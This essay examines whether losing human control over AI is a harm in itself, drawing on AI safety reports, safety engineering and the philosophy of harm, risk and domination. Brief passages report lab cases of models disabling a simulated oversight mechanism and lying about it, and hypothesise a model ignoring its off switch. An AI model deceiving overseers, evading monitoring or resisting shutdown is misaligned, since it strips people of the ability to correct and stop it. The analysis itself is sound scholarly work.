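# Is losing human control over AI a harm in itself, or only through its consequences?

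## What it means to lose control of an AI system, and why the harm is disputed

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this possibility in the early decades of computing. Regulators have since taken up the issue, largely because companies now deploy AI agents, which create files, act on websites and hand tasks to other software with little or no human oversight.

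Most writing on losing control of AI is about how likely it is and how much death or destruction it would cause. Less of it covers the narrower question of whether the loss harms anyone if nothing bad follows.

The answer depends partly on how we define damage, harm and wrong. Damage is death, injury, financial loss, destroyed property or a similar bad result of an event. Harm is whatever makes a person or group worse off, and people disagree over whether there can be harm without damage. A wrong is a violation of someone's rights, and it may leave the victim no worse off, as when someone reads a friend's diary and the friend never finds out.

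### Two official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations, comes closest to an international definition of loss of control, though it words the definition in two ways. The glossary keeps the previous edition's wording, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) end up outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The chapter on loss of control instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

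A case can meet one of these definitions and not the other. Suppose a country could get its power grid back from an AI system only by scrapping every computer in it. The way to regain control is clear but ruinously expensive, so the case meets the chapter's definition but not the glossary's. If nobody yet knows how to get the grid back, but the method will be cheap once someone finds it, the case meets the glossary's definition but not the chapter's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, uses the older phrase.

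*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the chapter's wording because, it says, that wording limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. The wording contains no such limit. Neither version mentions death or destruction, and a system that no one can ever recall would qualify even if it did its job well. A footnote in the same paper partly acknowledges this, saying that control can be permanently lost without extinction or catastrophe, though the likely result is a less than ideal future that people are then stuck with.

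The European Union defines loss of control in its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The Code's definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers the risks that arise from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification among the possible sources of those risks.

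The Code sets a much lower bar for loss of control. Suppose a company's model ignores its off switch from Friday night until Monday morning, when the one engineer who can cut the power comes back to work. This fits the Code's wording because people lost the ability to shut the model down. It fits neither of the international wordings because there was a clear and inexpensive way to regain control all weekend. The Code also includes the word "reliably", so even a model that obeys nine stop commands in ten meets its definition. The definitions also differ on whose control counts. A thief who steals a model and runs it takes it out of its owner's control, but the model is still under the thief's control.

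Neither definition settles whether the loss is itself a harm. The Code's wording suggests that it is a cause of harm, because the risks come *from* the lost ability. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as a combination of "the probability and severity of a harm", so anyone who calls loss of control a risk presupposes some harm, which the reader has to identify. The worst outcomes in its chapter on loss of control are the extinction and the marginalisation of humanity. Extinction is damage by any standard, but marginalisation might consist only of people no longer having a say.

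Researchers have not agreed on a definition either. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) found definitions ranging from a permanent loss of human oversight to a temporary departure from intended behaviour. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and sorts events by persistence and severity (how bad an event is, regardless of how likely).

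Carlucci and colleagues study coding agents inside the companies that build them. They define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, people lose control only when there is serious harm to prevent. In the plain sense of the term, people lose control when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system, whether or not damage follows. This sense is closest to the EU Code's, and has the advantage of leaving open whether losing control is a harm in itself.

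### Active and passive loss

In active loss of control, an AI system undermines the people who oversee it, for instance by deceiving them, disabling their monitoring or resisting shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory examples in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted.

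It is less clear how much such tests reveal about real deployments. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of the relevant abilities and tendencies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The evidence also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

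Passive loss of control does not require an AI system to rebel. Uuk and colleagues leave it out of their grading, but they explain that people delegate important decisions because their competitors do, or because they trust the system, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee usefully. For example, a bank whose last human credit officer retired five years ago could in principle overrule its lending model, but it no longer employs anyone who would know when to do so.

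The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only active loss of control. A separate section on human autonomy partly covers passive loss. The glossary describes human autonomy as an effective capacity to form and act on one's own goals, with meaningful options. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both kinds of loss under one heading, and adds that people might also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

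When a system deceives its operators to keep running, most people expect damage sooner or later, so it is hard to tell whether they are alarmed by the loss of control or by the damage they expect. Passive loss of control lets us consider the two separately, because the system may be doing exactly what people would have asked of it, and they may have given it the job willingly. If something bad has still happened in such a case, it must be something other than damage.

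### Hazard or loss

Safety engineers separate a bad outcome from the condition that leads to it. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, a *loss* is a harm, damage or cost that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For example, two airliners flying too close together are in a hazardous state, and a collision would be the loss. Usually the aircraft pass each other without colliding, so the hazard occurs without a loss.

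An STPA analyst first lists losses and hazards, then draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. The analyst next looks for commands that could be unsafe because they are missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration, and then works out how each could come about. In the theory behind the method, safety problems generally result from failures of control. Loss of control is therefore treated from the start as the route to losses, which makes it natural to classify it as a hazard rather than a loss.

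Barrett and colleagues apply this method to AI, and their survey of the field describes both sides of the dispute. On the view they find more common, losing control puts a system into a hazardous state. Anyone whose well-being depends on a system that humanity no longer controls is in danger, and the harm is whatever that danger may lead to. They cite an October 2025 post by Francesca Gomez, a risk-management specialist with the organisation Wiser Human, for the opposing view. The post, "We need a harm severity impact scale for loss of control", is their source for the position that loss of control is a harm in its own right, alongside financial loss and loss of life. As they describe this position, losing control over an AI is a psychological harm that should be prevented regardless of other consequences.

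In a March talk, *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities*, Gomez (2025) identifies hazards first and assesses their harmful impacts as a separate step, so Gomez has not simply overlooked the engineers' distinction.

The word "psychological" does narrow the claim, though, because operators who never notice that their commands have stopped working feel no distress. If they do notice and are distressed, a defender of the common view can count that distress as damage, since it is a bad result of the event. A harm that exists whether or not anyone minds would need a different basis, such as a claim to govern one's own affairs.

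STPA can't settle which side is right, because the stakeholders determine what counts as a loss. Carlucci and colleagues show how easily the classification can change. They use the same method as Barrett and colleagues, and the two groups share an author (Sean Fillingham), yet Carlucci and colleagues include "loss of human agency or control" over a company's infrastructure or codebase among their six losses, alongside the loss of intellectual property. Their hazards are conditions such as safeguards that don't match a model's actual abilities. They go further when they consider society, listing the loss of human agency over critical infrastructure alongside loss of life.

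This is weak evidence that losing control really is a harm, because a list of losses records what somebody already cares about. Carlucci and colleagues write that identifying losses takes judgement, and that other analysts could reasonably draw up different hazards from the same sources. But the method is compatible with either answer, so the common view can't be defended by appealing to safety engineering.

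### Control over the machine, or over what people want from it

So far, control has meant control over an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of such states, that someone wants. Power over a particular object is at most a means to achieving goals, and often isn't enough. In the paper's example, a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will remain hungry.

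On one account, a person or group needs four things to be in control. They must be able to set goals and reset them later, and they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in their way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. Finally, the parts of the system they rely on must have goals that fit well enough with their own and with each other's. Control also comes in levels, and it always belongs to a particular person or group. People can lose control over a minor matter and keep it over a major one, and one group can have control where another does not.

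So humanity might keep control of what it cares about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling the AI systems involved. People can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and Chin and colleagues argue that systems far below superintelligence can cause this.

Chin and colleagues' definition of control gives choosing a goal the same weight as carrying it out. A group that can no longer revise its goals has therefore lost part of its control, even if it achieves every existing goal as planned. The definition can seem to support the view that losing control is not a harm in itself, since people who still get what they want might not need to be able to switch off the machine that provides it. But that argument leaves out their ability to choose their goals.

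### A water supply that nobody can stop

A hypothetical case can separate loss of control from damage. A city hands its water supply to an AI system, which runs the pumps, valves and treatment works. The operators later discover they can no longer stop the system or change what it does. It runs well for years, supplying clean water and hurting nobody, until the city retires it at the end of its useful life.

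Under the EU Code's wording, the operators had lost control for that whole period. Under the wordings in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the answer depends on how hard it would have been to take the supply back, and the retirement suggests there was some way to do so, if only by waiting. On Chin and colleagues' account, the city kept getting its goal of clean water but lost the ability to reset that goal. The residents could not have got softer water, or drawn less from the river in a dry summer, if they had wanted to. And if the same water was going to arrive whatever they decided, its arrival looks like a foregone conclusion, which Chin and colleagues' definition does not count as control.

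An STPA analyst would call those years hazardous without much hesitation. Whether they also contained a loss depends on what one thinks the residents had at stake, and there are four main views:

- On the consequence view, loss of control is not a harm, and it matters only because it makes damage more likely.
- On the risk-harm view, exposure to a higher probability of damage is already a harm, even if the damage never comes.
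- On the option-value view, loss of control is a present loss because it removes the chance to change course after learning more.
- On the self-determination view, loss of control is bad in itself because people no longer govern their own affairs, however well things go (some of its defenders put this in terms of domination, meaning subjection to another's power to interfere at will and with impunity, even if that power is never used).

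The risk-harm and option-value views both imply that something was wrong even in the city's good years, but only because the future was uncertain. If everyone had known from the first day that the supply would never fail and that no resident would ever want it run differently, there would have been no risk to bear and no option worth keeping. Only the self-determination view would still imply that something was wrong.

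## Whether control lost without injury meets any definition of harm

The residents in the water-supply case drank clean water for years from a system that nobody could stop. Whether this harmed them depends on what harm is, and philosophers have several rival accounts. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, found that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm don't define harm, and that the rest typically rely on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Legislators also rely on the word. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposal for its AI Act.

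### Worse off than what?

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. For the city, the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the operators had kept control, the same software would have run the same pumps, and the water would have been just as clean. If the city had never handed over its water supply, its own staff would have run it, perhaps with a few more burst mains and notices to boil the water. In both comparisons, the residents' water is no worse than it would have been.

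The residents were worse off only if being able to stop the system was itself good for them, which depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is pleasure and freedom from pain, they lost nothing, because nobody's experience changed. If it is getting what one wants, the answer depends on why they wanted control. A woman who wants a dry Saturday only because she has planned a barbecue gains nothing from the dry weather once she has cancelled the barbecue. Most people probably want an off switch in the same way, for what it would let them prevent, so they lost nothing if nobody needed it. But a resident who wanted the town to govern its own water as an end in itself did lose something. Other theories list things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If self-government is on the list, every resident was worse off, including those who would gladly have given control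 away.

The counterfactual account's answer therefore depends on the theory of wellbeing used with it. The account also faces what Diberardino and colleagues describe as the pre-emption problem, which is that it does not count an event as harmful if the event prevents a greater harm. Suppose that on the night the operators lost control, one of them was about to misread a gauge and poison the water supply. On this account, losing control harmed nobody, even if control is part of wellbeing, because the poisoning would have been worse. Anyone who thinks the residents still lost something has to claim that they were harmed in one respect, rather than overall. Most defenders of control need only this weaker claim, since few of them think that being able to stop an AI matters more than preventing a cholera outbreak.

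Feinberg defines harm as a setback to an interest, and an interest as anything in which a person has a stake. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, explains that Feinberg separates welfare interests from ulterior ones. Welfare interests are what people need before they can pursue much else, such as physical health and freedom from coercion. Ulterior interests are people's goals and projects, such as professional achievement or political power. The water system made no threats and gave no orders, so it coerced nobody. But a councillor elected on a promise of softer water had an ulterior interest in directing the system, and the loss of control set that interest back. It is harder to say which interest was set back for a resident who had never thought about the waterworks.

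Diberardino and colleagues point out that people can have a stake in almost anything, and that they can fail to notice a setback because their preferences have adapted to it. Adapted preferences matter especially for passive loss of control. People who have lived for twenty years with a system they cannot direct may have stopped wanting to direct it. Feinberg's account allows that the system harmed them anyway, but anyone who says so claims to know their interests better than they do.

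On non-comparative accounts, an event harms someone if it puts them in a bad state, whatever the alternative was, so a paramedic who breaks a rib while restarting a heart still causes harm. Pain, injury and disease are clearly bad states. Dependence on a machine one cannot direct is harder to classify, because if it is a bad state, nearly everyone was already in it. No single resident could have stopped the water supply when the council ran it, and none can stop the national grid.

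The change was to the city's position as a body, so the claim has to be that a group suffered harm. Some definitions allow for that. Diberardino and colleagues quote one from the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron that includes setbacks to the interests of an "entity or society". On another account, harm is the loss of certain basic goods. This fits the phrase "loss of control" well, but someone still has to show that control is one of those goods.

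### The stranger in your bed

The residents' complaint might be that they were wronged, not that they were harmed. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the locks. He puts his own sheets over yours, takes a nap in hypoallergenic pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything clean. You are no worse off by any ordinary standard, but he has still wronged you, because it was for you to decide who sleeps in your bed.

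Ripstein argues against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. It seems proper to forbid an undetected nap in someone else's house, but the harm principle can't explain why. A thousand such naps in a thousand houses would do no damage, so they can't be treated like pollution, where trivial discharges add up to serious harm. Ripstein would replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", which permits only those restrictions that secure people's independence from one another.

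The water-supply case is much like the nap. Nothing broke, the residents noticed nothing, and the city's water supply ran for years without the city having a say. But the city had invited the AI system in, so a closer comparison is a house-sitter who changes the locks, ignores your calls, waters the plants and returns the house immaculate on the agreed date. Most people would still call that a wrong.

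Some philosophers prefer to broaden the idea of harm rather than accept wrongs that harm nobody. In *Harmless Rapes?*, Spena (2010) agrees that the nap example defeats a narrow version of the harm principle, but denies that this is the only plausible version. Spena is mainly responding to the legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute, who discussed the rape of an unconscious person who never finds out. They consider this a wrong without harm because they define harm as a change for the worse in someone's life. Spena argues that rape can never be harmless once we understand harm properly. If violating a right is enough for harm, then losing control of an AI system can also be a harm, wherever people had a right to that control. But we would then have to establish the violation before we could call it a harm, so we could not cite the harm as further evidence that something had gone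 wrong.

Gardner and Shute also argue that rape victims feel violated because rape is a violation. If the feeling were all that was wrong with the act, the victim would have had nothing to feel violated about, and the distress would be irrational. The same reasoning is a problem for the position, described by Barrett and colleagues, that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm in its own right. Suppose an operator learns that the stop command hasn't worked for a year and can't sleep that night. The operator could be afraid of what nearly happened, which the consequence view explains easily. Or the operator may be reacting to something that was already wrong, in which case the distress is a symptom of that harm or wrong.

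Treating lost control as a wrong does not make consequences irrelevant either. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, accepts that people have the final say over their own bodies and property even when they use it badly, for example by tattooing a giant squid across their whole face. Gardner then asks what justifies giving them that say. A plausible answer is that private property, with some checks on it, leads to less waste and cruelty overall than the alternatives, much as democracy may be the least bad way of limiting misrule. On that reasoning, the nap is wrong because it breaks a rule that does good in general, even though this nap did no damage. A human right to the final say over machines could have the same basis, in which case it would weaken if machines came to govern better without us. Gardner doesn't think only results matter, though, and adds that acting freely is sometimes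 more important than acting wisely.

Tadros (2011) concludes that the criminal law needs both the harm principle and the sovereignty principle. The first cannot explain why the state may forbid certain harmless intrusions. The second makes protection from harm depend on sovereignty, which is an odd basis for protecting people who lack the capacity for it. A baby in the city, for example, had no say over the water but could have become ill from it.

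### Who commits the wrong

A wrong needs a wrongdoer. Diberardino and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Bradley's point that explosions and earthquakes harm people just as human actions do. They add that an earthquake can't wrong anyone, although the people responsible for shoddy construction or inadequate building codes can. If a neighbour's cat, rather than Ripstein, had slept on your bed, nobody would have wronged you unless the neighbour had trained it to get in.

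If an AI system is not a responsible agent, it can no more commit a wrong than the cat can, however cleverly it got past the lock. Any wrong was committed by people. The supplier may have promised a stop command that it never tested under load. The council may have signed the contract without asking about it, or the operators may have discovered the fault and kept quiet. None of these failings is unique to AI. Concealing the fault wrongs the residents even if the stop command works again the next morning.

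The difficulty comes when nobody was at fault. Suppose the supplier, the council and the operators took every reasonable precaution, and the stop command failed anyway. The residents are in the same position as if the supplier had been careless. But if lost control is bad only because it is a wrong, it was bad for them only in the careless case, which seems hard to accept for anyone who thinks control matters in itself. Treating lost control as a harm avoids this problem, because harm can occur without anyone being at fault. Diberardino and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who observes that a person can suffer the same harm from wrongful conduct as from natural causes.

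Passive loss of control often has no culprit. A bank's managers may delegate a little more to AI each year until the last credit officer retires, and each choice is within their rights. Consent normally removes the wrong, just as a guest invited into a house isn't trespassing. But while the managers can consent for themselves and the bank, it isn't clear that they can consent for borrowers or for whoever runs the bank in thirty years.

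The choice between "harm" and "wrong" also affects what people owe one another afterwards. Diberardino and colleagues explain that someone can be harmed without anybody having to make amends, as when a company has good reason to lay off an employee, whereas a wrong brings stronger obligations. They say that nobody should build a system they can reasonably expect to wrong people, but that some harm is unavoidable and designers should work to reduce it. The city should therefore not have installed an unstoppable water system if it wrongs the residents, but if the system only harms them, the city can weigh that harm against the cleaner water.

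### Finkelstein's case that risk is a harm

According to the risk-harm view, being in danger is itself a harm. Once the operators could no longer stop the system, any fault would have lasted longer and made more people ill, so everyone who drank the tap water was in more danger than before. If this view is right, the residents were harmed even in the city's good years, whether or not control is valuable in itself.

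The best-known defence of the view that risk is itself a harm is *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), by the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein. According to Rowe, Finkelstein adopts Feinberg's definition of harm and argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Imposing such a risk damages that interest and so lowers the person's "baseline welfare". A further argument is that, other things being equal, people prefer to have a chance of a benefit and prefer not to have a chance of being hurt. Thwarting a preference makes a person worse off, and a risk thwarts the preference to avoid harm. Finkelstein means objective risk, which is how often something happens in cases of a given kind, whatever anyone believes about it.

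Much of the interest in the question comes from tort law, which covers compensation for injuries and other civil wrongs. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) collects scholars' statements that tort liability requires harm, including one by Finkelstein. If risk is a harm, healthy people could in principle sue over exposure alone, and courts have had to rule on such claims.

On Finkelstein's view, losing control is a harm only if it raises people's risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of contaminated water was 2% when the city's own staff ran the supply, would be 0.5% under an AI system with a working stop command, and is 1% without one. The residents face twice the risk they would under the system they were promised, but half the risk they faced when staff ran the supply. If the operators tended to intervene at the wrong moments, losing the stop command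 might lower the risk, and by Finkelstein's reasoning the loss would then benefit the residents.

Another legal philosopher, Stephen Perry (not the co-author of *Negligence Without Harm*), argues that risk by itself damages no interest. *Lex Loci* (2013), a student law journal, summarises his reasoning. If the universe is deterministic, so that earlier events fix everything that happens later, someone with full information could divide the people exposed to a danger into those who will be injured and those who won't. Only the injured suffer a setback to their health, and the risk the others supposedly bore was only our ignorance about which group they were in.

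According to *Lex Loci*, Finkelstein answers that this shows something only if injuries and other bad outcomes are the only harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute. That reply is fair, but Finkelstein still has to show that the interest in avoiding risk is separate from the interest in staying healthy, and most people seem to dislike risk because they dislike getting hurt. Like the woman with the cancelled barbecue, they may lose nothing when a wish of that kind goes unmet. The argument from preferences still has defenders, including Zhou (2024) in *Undesirably risky affairs*.

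### Risk as a loss of safe options

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that the harm lies in the loss of options. The argument builds on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of autonomy, on which people need enough acceptable options to plan their own lives. In one of Oberdiek's examples, reported by Rowe, Beth lays a trap on a path. Adam might never walk that way and so never get hurt, but he can no longer walk it safely. Oberdiek counts the loss of that option as a harm, though not a material one.

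This fits the water-supply case better than Finkelstein's argument does. Before the operators lost control, a resident could rely on tap water knowing that someone could intervene if it went bad. The loss of control took away that option. How much this mattered would depend on what else was available. A family that could afford bottled water lost little, but a dialysis clinic lost much more, because it needs a lot of clean water and can't easily get it elsewhere.

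Rowe objects that the trap example makes Oberdiek's position look stronger than it is. Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and Rowe doubts that risk measured this way can interfere with anybody. In Rowe's example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who doesn't know she is there, and pulls the trigger. She believes she has loaded one bullet and left five chambers empty, but the cartridge is a blank. By Oberdiek's measure Adam faced a one-in-six risk of death, yet there was no bullet, and the danger was only in Beth's mind. A trap makes a path less safe only if it is really there, whatever anyone believes.

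A stop command that doesn't work is more like the trap than the blank, because it is a fact about the machine that was true before anybody discovered it. Rowe's objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that an option was lost, but that loss no longer depends on probability. The residents no longer had anyone who could step in, and that is simply a loss of control. When the argument from safe options works for AI, it is much closer to the option-value and self-determination views than to the idea that risk is a harm.

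Adriana Placani, whose account Rowe also discusses, argues that imposing a risk on someone without their consent wrongs them, and that the wrong itself harms them by setting back an interest in dignity. Rowe replies that Beth wrongs Adam by firing the revolver whether or not it could have hurt him. The affront to his dignity is the same with a blank as with a bullet, so the risk adds nothing to it. Applied to AI, this would mean that the harm is the carelessness of the people who deployed the system, and a blameless failure would again not count as harm.

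### A danger that comes to nothing

The most obvious objection to the risk-harm view is that a danger that never materialises seems to leave nobody worse off. Two hypothetical cities each went twenty years without using their stop command. The command worked only in the first city, but residents of both had the same health and the same water bills. It is hard to find anything that went worse for residents of the second.

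Rowe sharpens the objection with a case called Deadly Bingo. Beth wires a gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, points it at the unsuspecting Adam, and sets it to fire if ball 13 comes out. If the risk harms Adam, the harm should start at some moment. It can't start when Beth builds the machine, because there is no risk until she switches it on. It can't start when the ball comes out, because the matter is then settled and the risk is over. That leaves the time when the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor, who knows every prior cause, can tell that ball 13 will not come out. A rational guardian of Adam's interests who learned this would pay nothing to remove the risk. If the risk were itself a harm, the guardian should be willing to pay something.

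One way to resist is to compare the risk to a stolen lottery ticket. If a thief takes your ticket the day before the draw, you have lost something you could have sold, and it would be odd to withdraw your complaint when the number doesn't come up. A chance of illness might have a negative price in the same way. But people pay for lottery tickets only because they don't know the result. A buyer who knew your ticket was a losing one would pay nothing for it, just as the guardian would pay nothing to stop the bingo machine.

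Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, gives the fullest reply to Rowe, which depends on what probability is. Stefánsson takes the objective probability of an event to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed about the relevant facts as possible. Stefánsson compares this kind of risk to temperature, which the facts determine whether or not anyone measures it. Hot weather can make running unsafe, and likewise an undiagnosed heart condition can set back a person's interest in safety, even if the heart never fails.

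On this definition, Deadly Bingo no longer works as a counterexample. If perfect prediction is possible, the best possible judgement gives ball 13 zero probability of coming out, so Adam faced no risk and the case can't show that risks are harmless. Otherwise, Adam may have been at risk, and a sensible guardian might well pay to end that risk.

Stefánsson's reply is consistent, but how much harm from risk alone it allows for depends on how much the ideal reasoner can know. If perfect prediction is possible, every danger that comes to nothing had a probability of zero all along, so nobody is ever harmed by risk alone, including in the water-supply case. On this view, risk alone can have harmed the city only if there are limits on what even an ideal reasoner could foresee. Those limits are hard to set for software. A reasoner who could run an exact copy of the system on every future sensor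 reading would know far more about it than any doctor could know about a patient's heart, while one limited to what engineers can find out today would see a good deal of danger.

### Whose evidence sets the size of the risk

More generally, to say how badly a risk harmed the residents, we need to know how large the risk was, which depends on whose evidence we use.

Suppose the stop command fails in January and an auditor discovers this in June. If the risk is whatever the operators reasonably believe it to be, it rises in June, although nothing about the pumps has changed. The residents then suffer more harm because somebody checked, and the city could have prevented the increase by cancelling the audit. Oberdiek anticipates part of this problem by asking for an estimate that is justifiable from the victim's side as well as the imposer's, so that people who create risks cannot play them down.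 A reasonable operator would also have tested the stop command. Even so, the amount of harm would depend on the available evidence rather than the condition of the water system.

Finkelstein's frequencies avoid this, but they require a group of similar cases to count. On the standard reading, which Stefánsson gives, saying that Beth has a 10% risk of a heart attack means that 10% of people who are relevantly similar to her have one. It is not clear which cases are relevantly similar to the city's. Automated water systems have long records and seldom poison anyone. AI systems that ignore stop commands are few and recent, and few of them have run waterworks. These two groups give different figures. The city's system may also be the only one of its kind, in which case there would be no other cases from which to calculate a frequency.

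Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that there is no normative basis for regulating by frequencies, and that American regulators should stop doing so. Adler also argues that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

Rowe ends by warning that even if someone identified an interest that objective risk sets back, the discovery would give people little guidance, because they usually can't tell how large an objective risk they are imposing. The warning applies to AI as well. Uuk and colleagues' term "weakly plausible" doesn't specify a probability, so a regulator who wanted to fine a company in proportion to the risk it had imposed would have little basis for calculating the fine.

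### What AI safety engineers count as harm

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) says that the field of system safety has for decades tried to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. The paper proposes counting psychological harm too for AI systems, even where it doesn't lead to accidents. It defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, with a threshold low enough to include frustration and alienation. It cites social media regulation as a precedent, since the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

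They leave out systemic harms, which they describe as broad effects on communities, institutions or the structure of society, such as the erosion of democratic norms and of personal autonomy. They argue mainly that existing methods can't identify and measure risks that unfold over decades and depend on politics and culture, and that a definition of safety that covered every social ill would overload the discipline. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

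Under this proposal, the residents suffered no safety-related harm as long as they didn't know that the stop command did not work. If a newspaper reported it and people became anxious, their anxiety would count. The loss of self-government would not count in either case. Fearnley and colleagues would place it under ethical AI, a wider category that also covers social, political and economic harms. A safety assessor following their advice could therefore pass the water system while an ethics board rejected it.

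But Fearnley and colleagues call systemic harms "harms" throughout, so it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that lost autonomy harms nobody. They argue for leaving these harms out because safety engineers aren't equipped to assess them, and a better method of measurement would weaken that argument.

They illustrate their proposal with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of risk assessment. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds barriers on each side. In their example, the unwanted event is a chatbot producing toxic content. For the city, it might be "operators cannot stop the system", with an untested update on the left, sickness and public alarm on the right, and an independent way of cutting the power as a barrier. The self-determination view would need another entry on the right, such as "the city no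 longer governs its water", which happens every time the middle event does. No barrier could separate the two, so the city could prevent that consequence only by preventing the loss of control.

Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" has expanded to cover both milder problems and new kinds of problem. "Harm" would expand in the same two ways if it included small exposures to danger and lost control without injury, respectively. The view that risk is itself a harm also fits badly with the usual definitions of AI safety. *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, also by Habli, defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" caused by the use of AI. If risk is a harm, safety would have to include freedom from the risk of being at risk, and it is hard to see where an assessor should stop.

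Research by AIAAIC, a group that tracks AI incidents, found that companies and academics regularly confuse risks with harms, according to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. One example is a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. AIAAIC treats this as an error because it reserves "harm" for damage or loss that has already occurred, and a missing fail-safe may never hurt anybody. Finkelstein could defend the entry if the missing fail-safe left people in more danger.

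## Arguments that losing control violates self-determination

Even if the water was clean and the risk was negligible, the city's residents could complain that they no longer ran their own affairs. The most developed version of this complaint comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Republicans hold that people are not free if they have a master, even a kind one.

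### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive this idea. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes his 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices that the other is in a position to make. To interfere is to remove an option, replace it with a more burdensome one or misrepresent it. If an employer could sack a clerk for attending a rally and face no penalty, the employer dominates the clerk in that choice, even if the clerk attends every rally and keeps the job.

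The traditional example is a slave whose master never gives an order. The slave farms, travels and talks as he likes, but only because the master lets him. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) calls the master's power standby control and says that Roman republicans considered such a slave unfree. His modern parallels are a husband who has powers by law or custom that his wife lacks, and an employer who can fire people at will. Both dominate even if they would rather not have the power.

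Thomas Hobbes thought that people are unfree only when something stops them doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then become free by learning to enjoy prison, and concluded that freedom requires all of a person's options to be open, including those the person doesn't want. Philip Pettit adds that no one else can have the power to close them. If Berlin and Pettit are right, people don't become free by getting used to an AI they can't stop.

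Republicans accept some restrictions. In an example of Pettit's that Hamilton repeats, an alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard. Laws also restrict people, but they need not dominate anyone if citizens share control over them. For Pettit, domination matters most when it affects basic liberties, such as speech, movement and choice of work. People are secure enough in these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which Pettit calls the eyeball test.

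Domination doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, considers someone who learns only afterwards that another party had power over them. That person can truly say they were in a worse position at the time than they had realised. Operators who discover in June that their stop command failed in January could say the same.

Pettit's objection also does not depend on probability, which separates his position from the view that risk is a harm. He accepts that people will worry more about a master who is likely to turn on them. But he holds that they also have a complaint about being in someone's power, which stays the same however small that likelihood is. The complaint applies even to a master who is certain never to interfere and so poses no risk.

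### Sparrow's case against friendly AI

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who take that possibility seriously have concentrated on making future AI friendly, so that it cares about human welfare. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that we would be unfree even if this effort succeeded completely.

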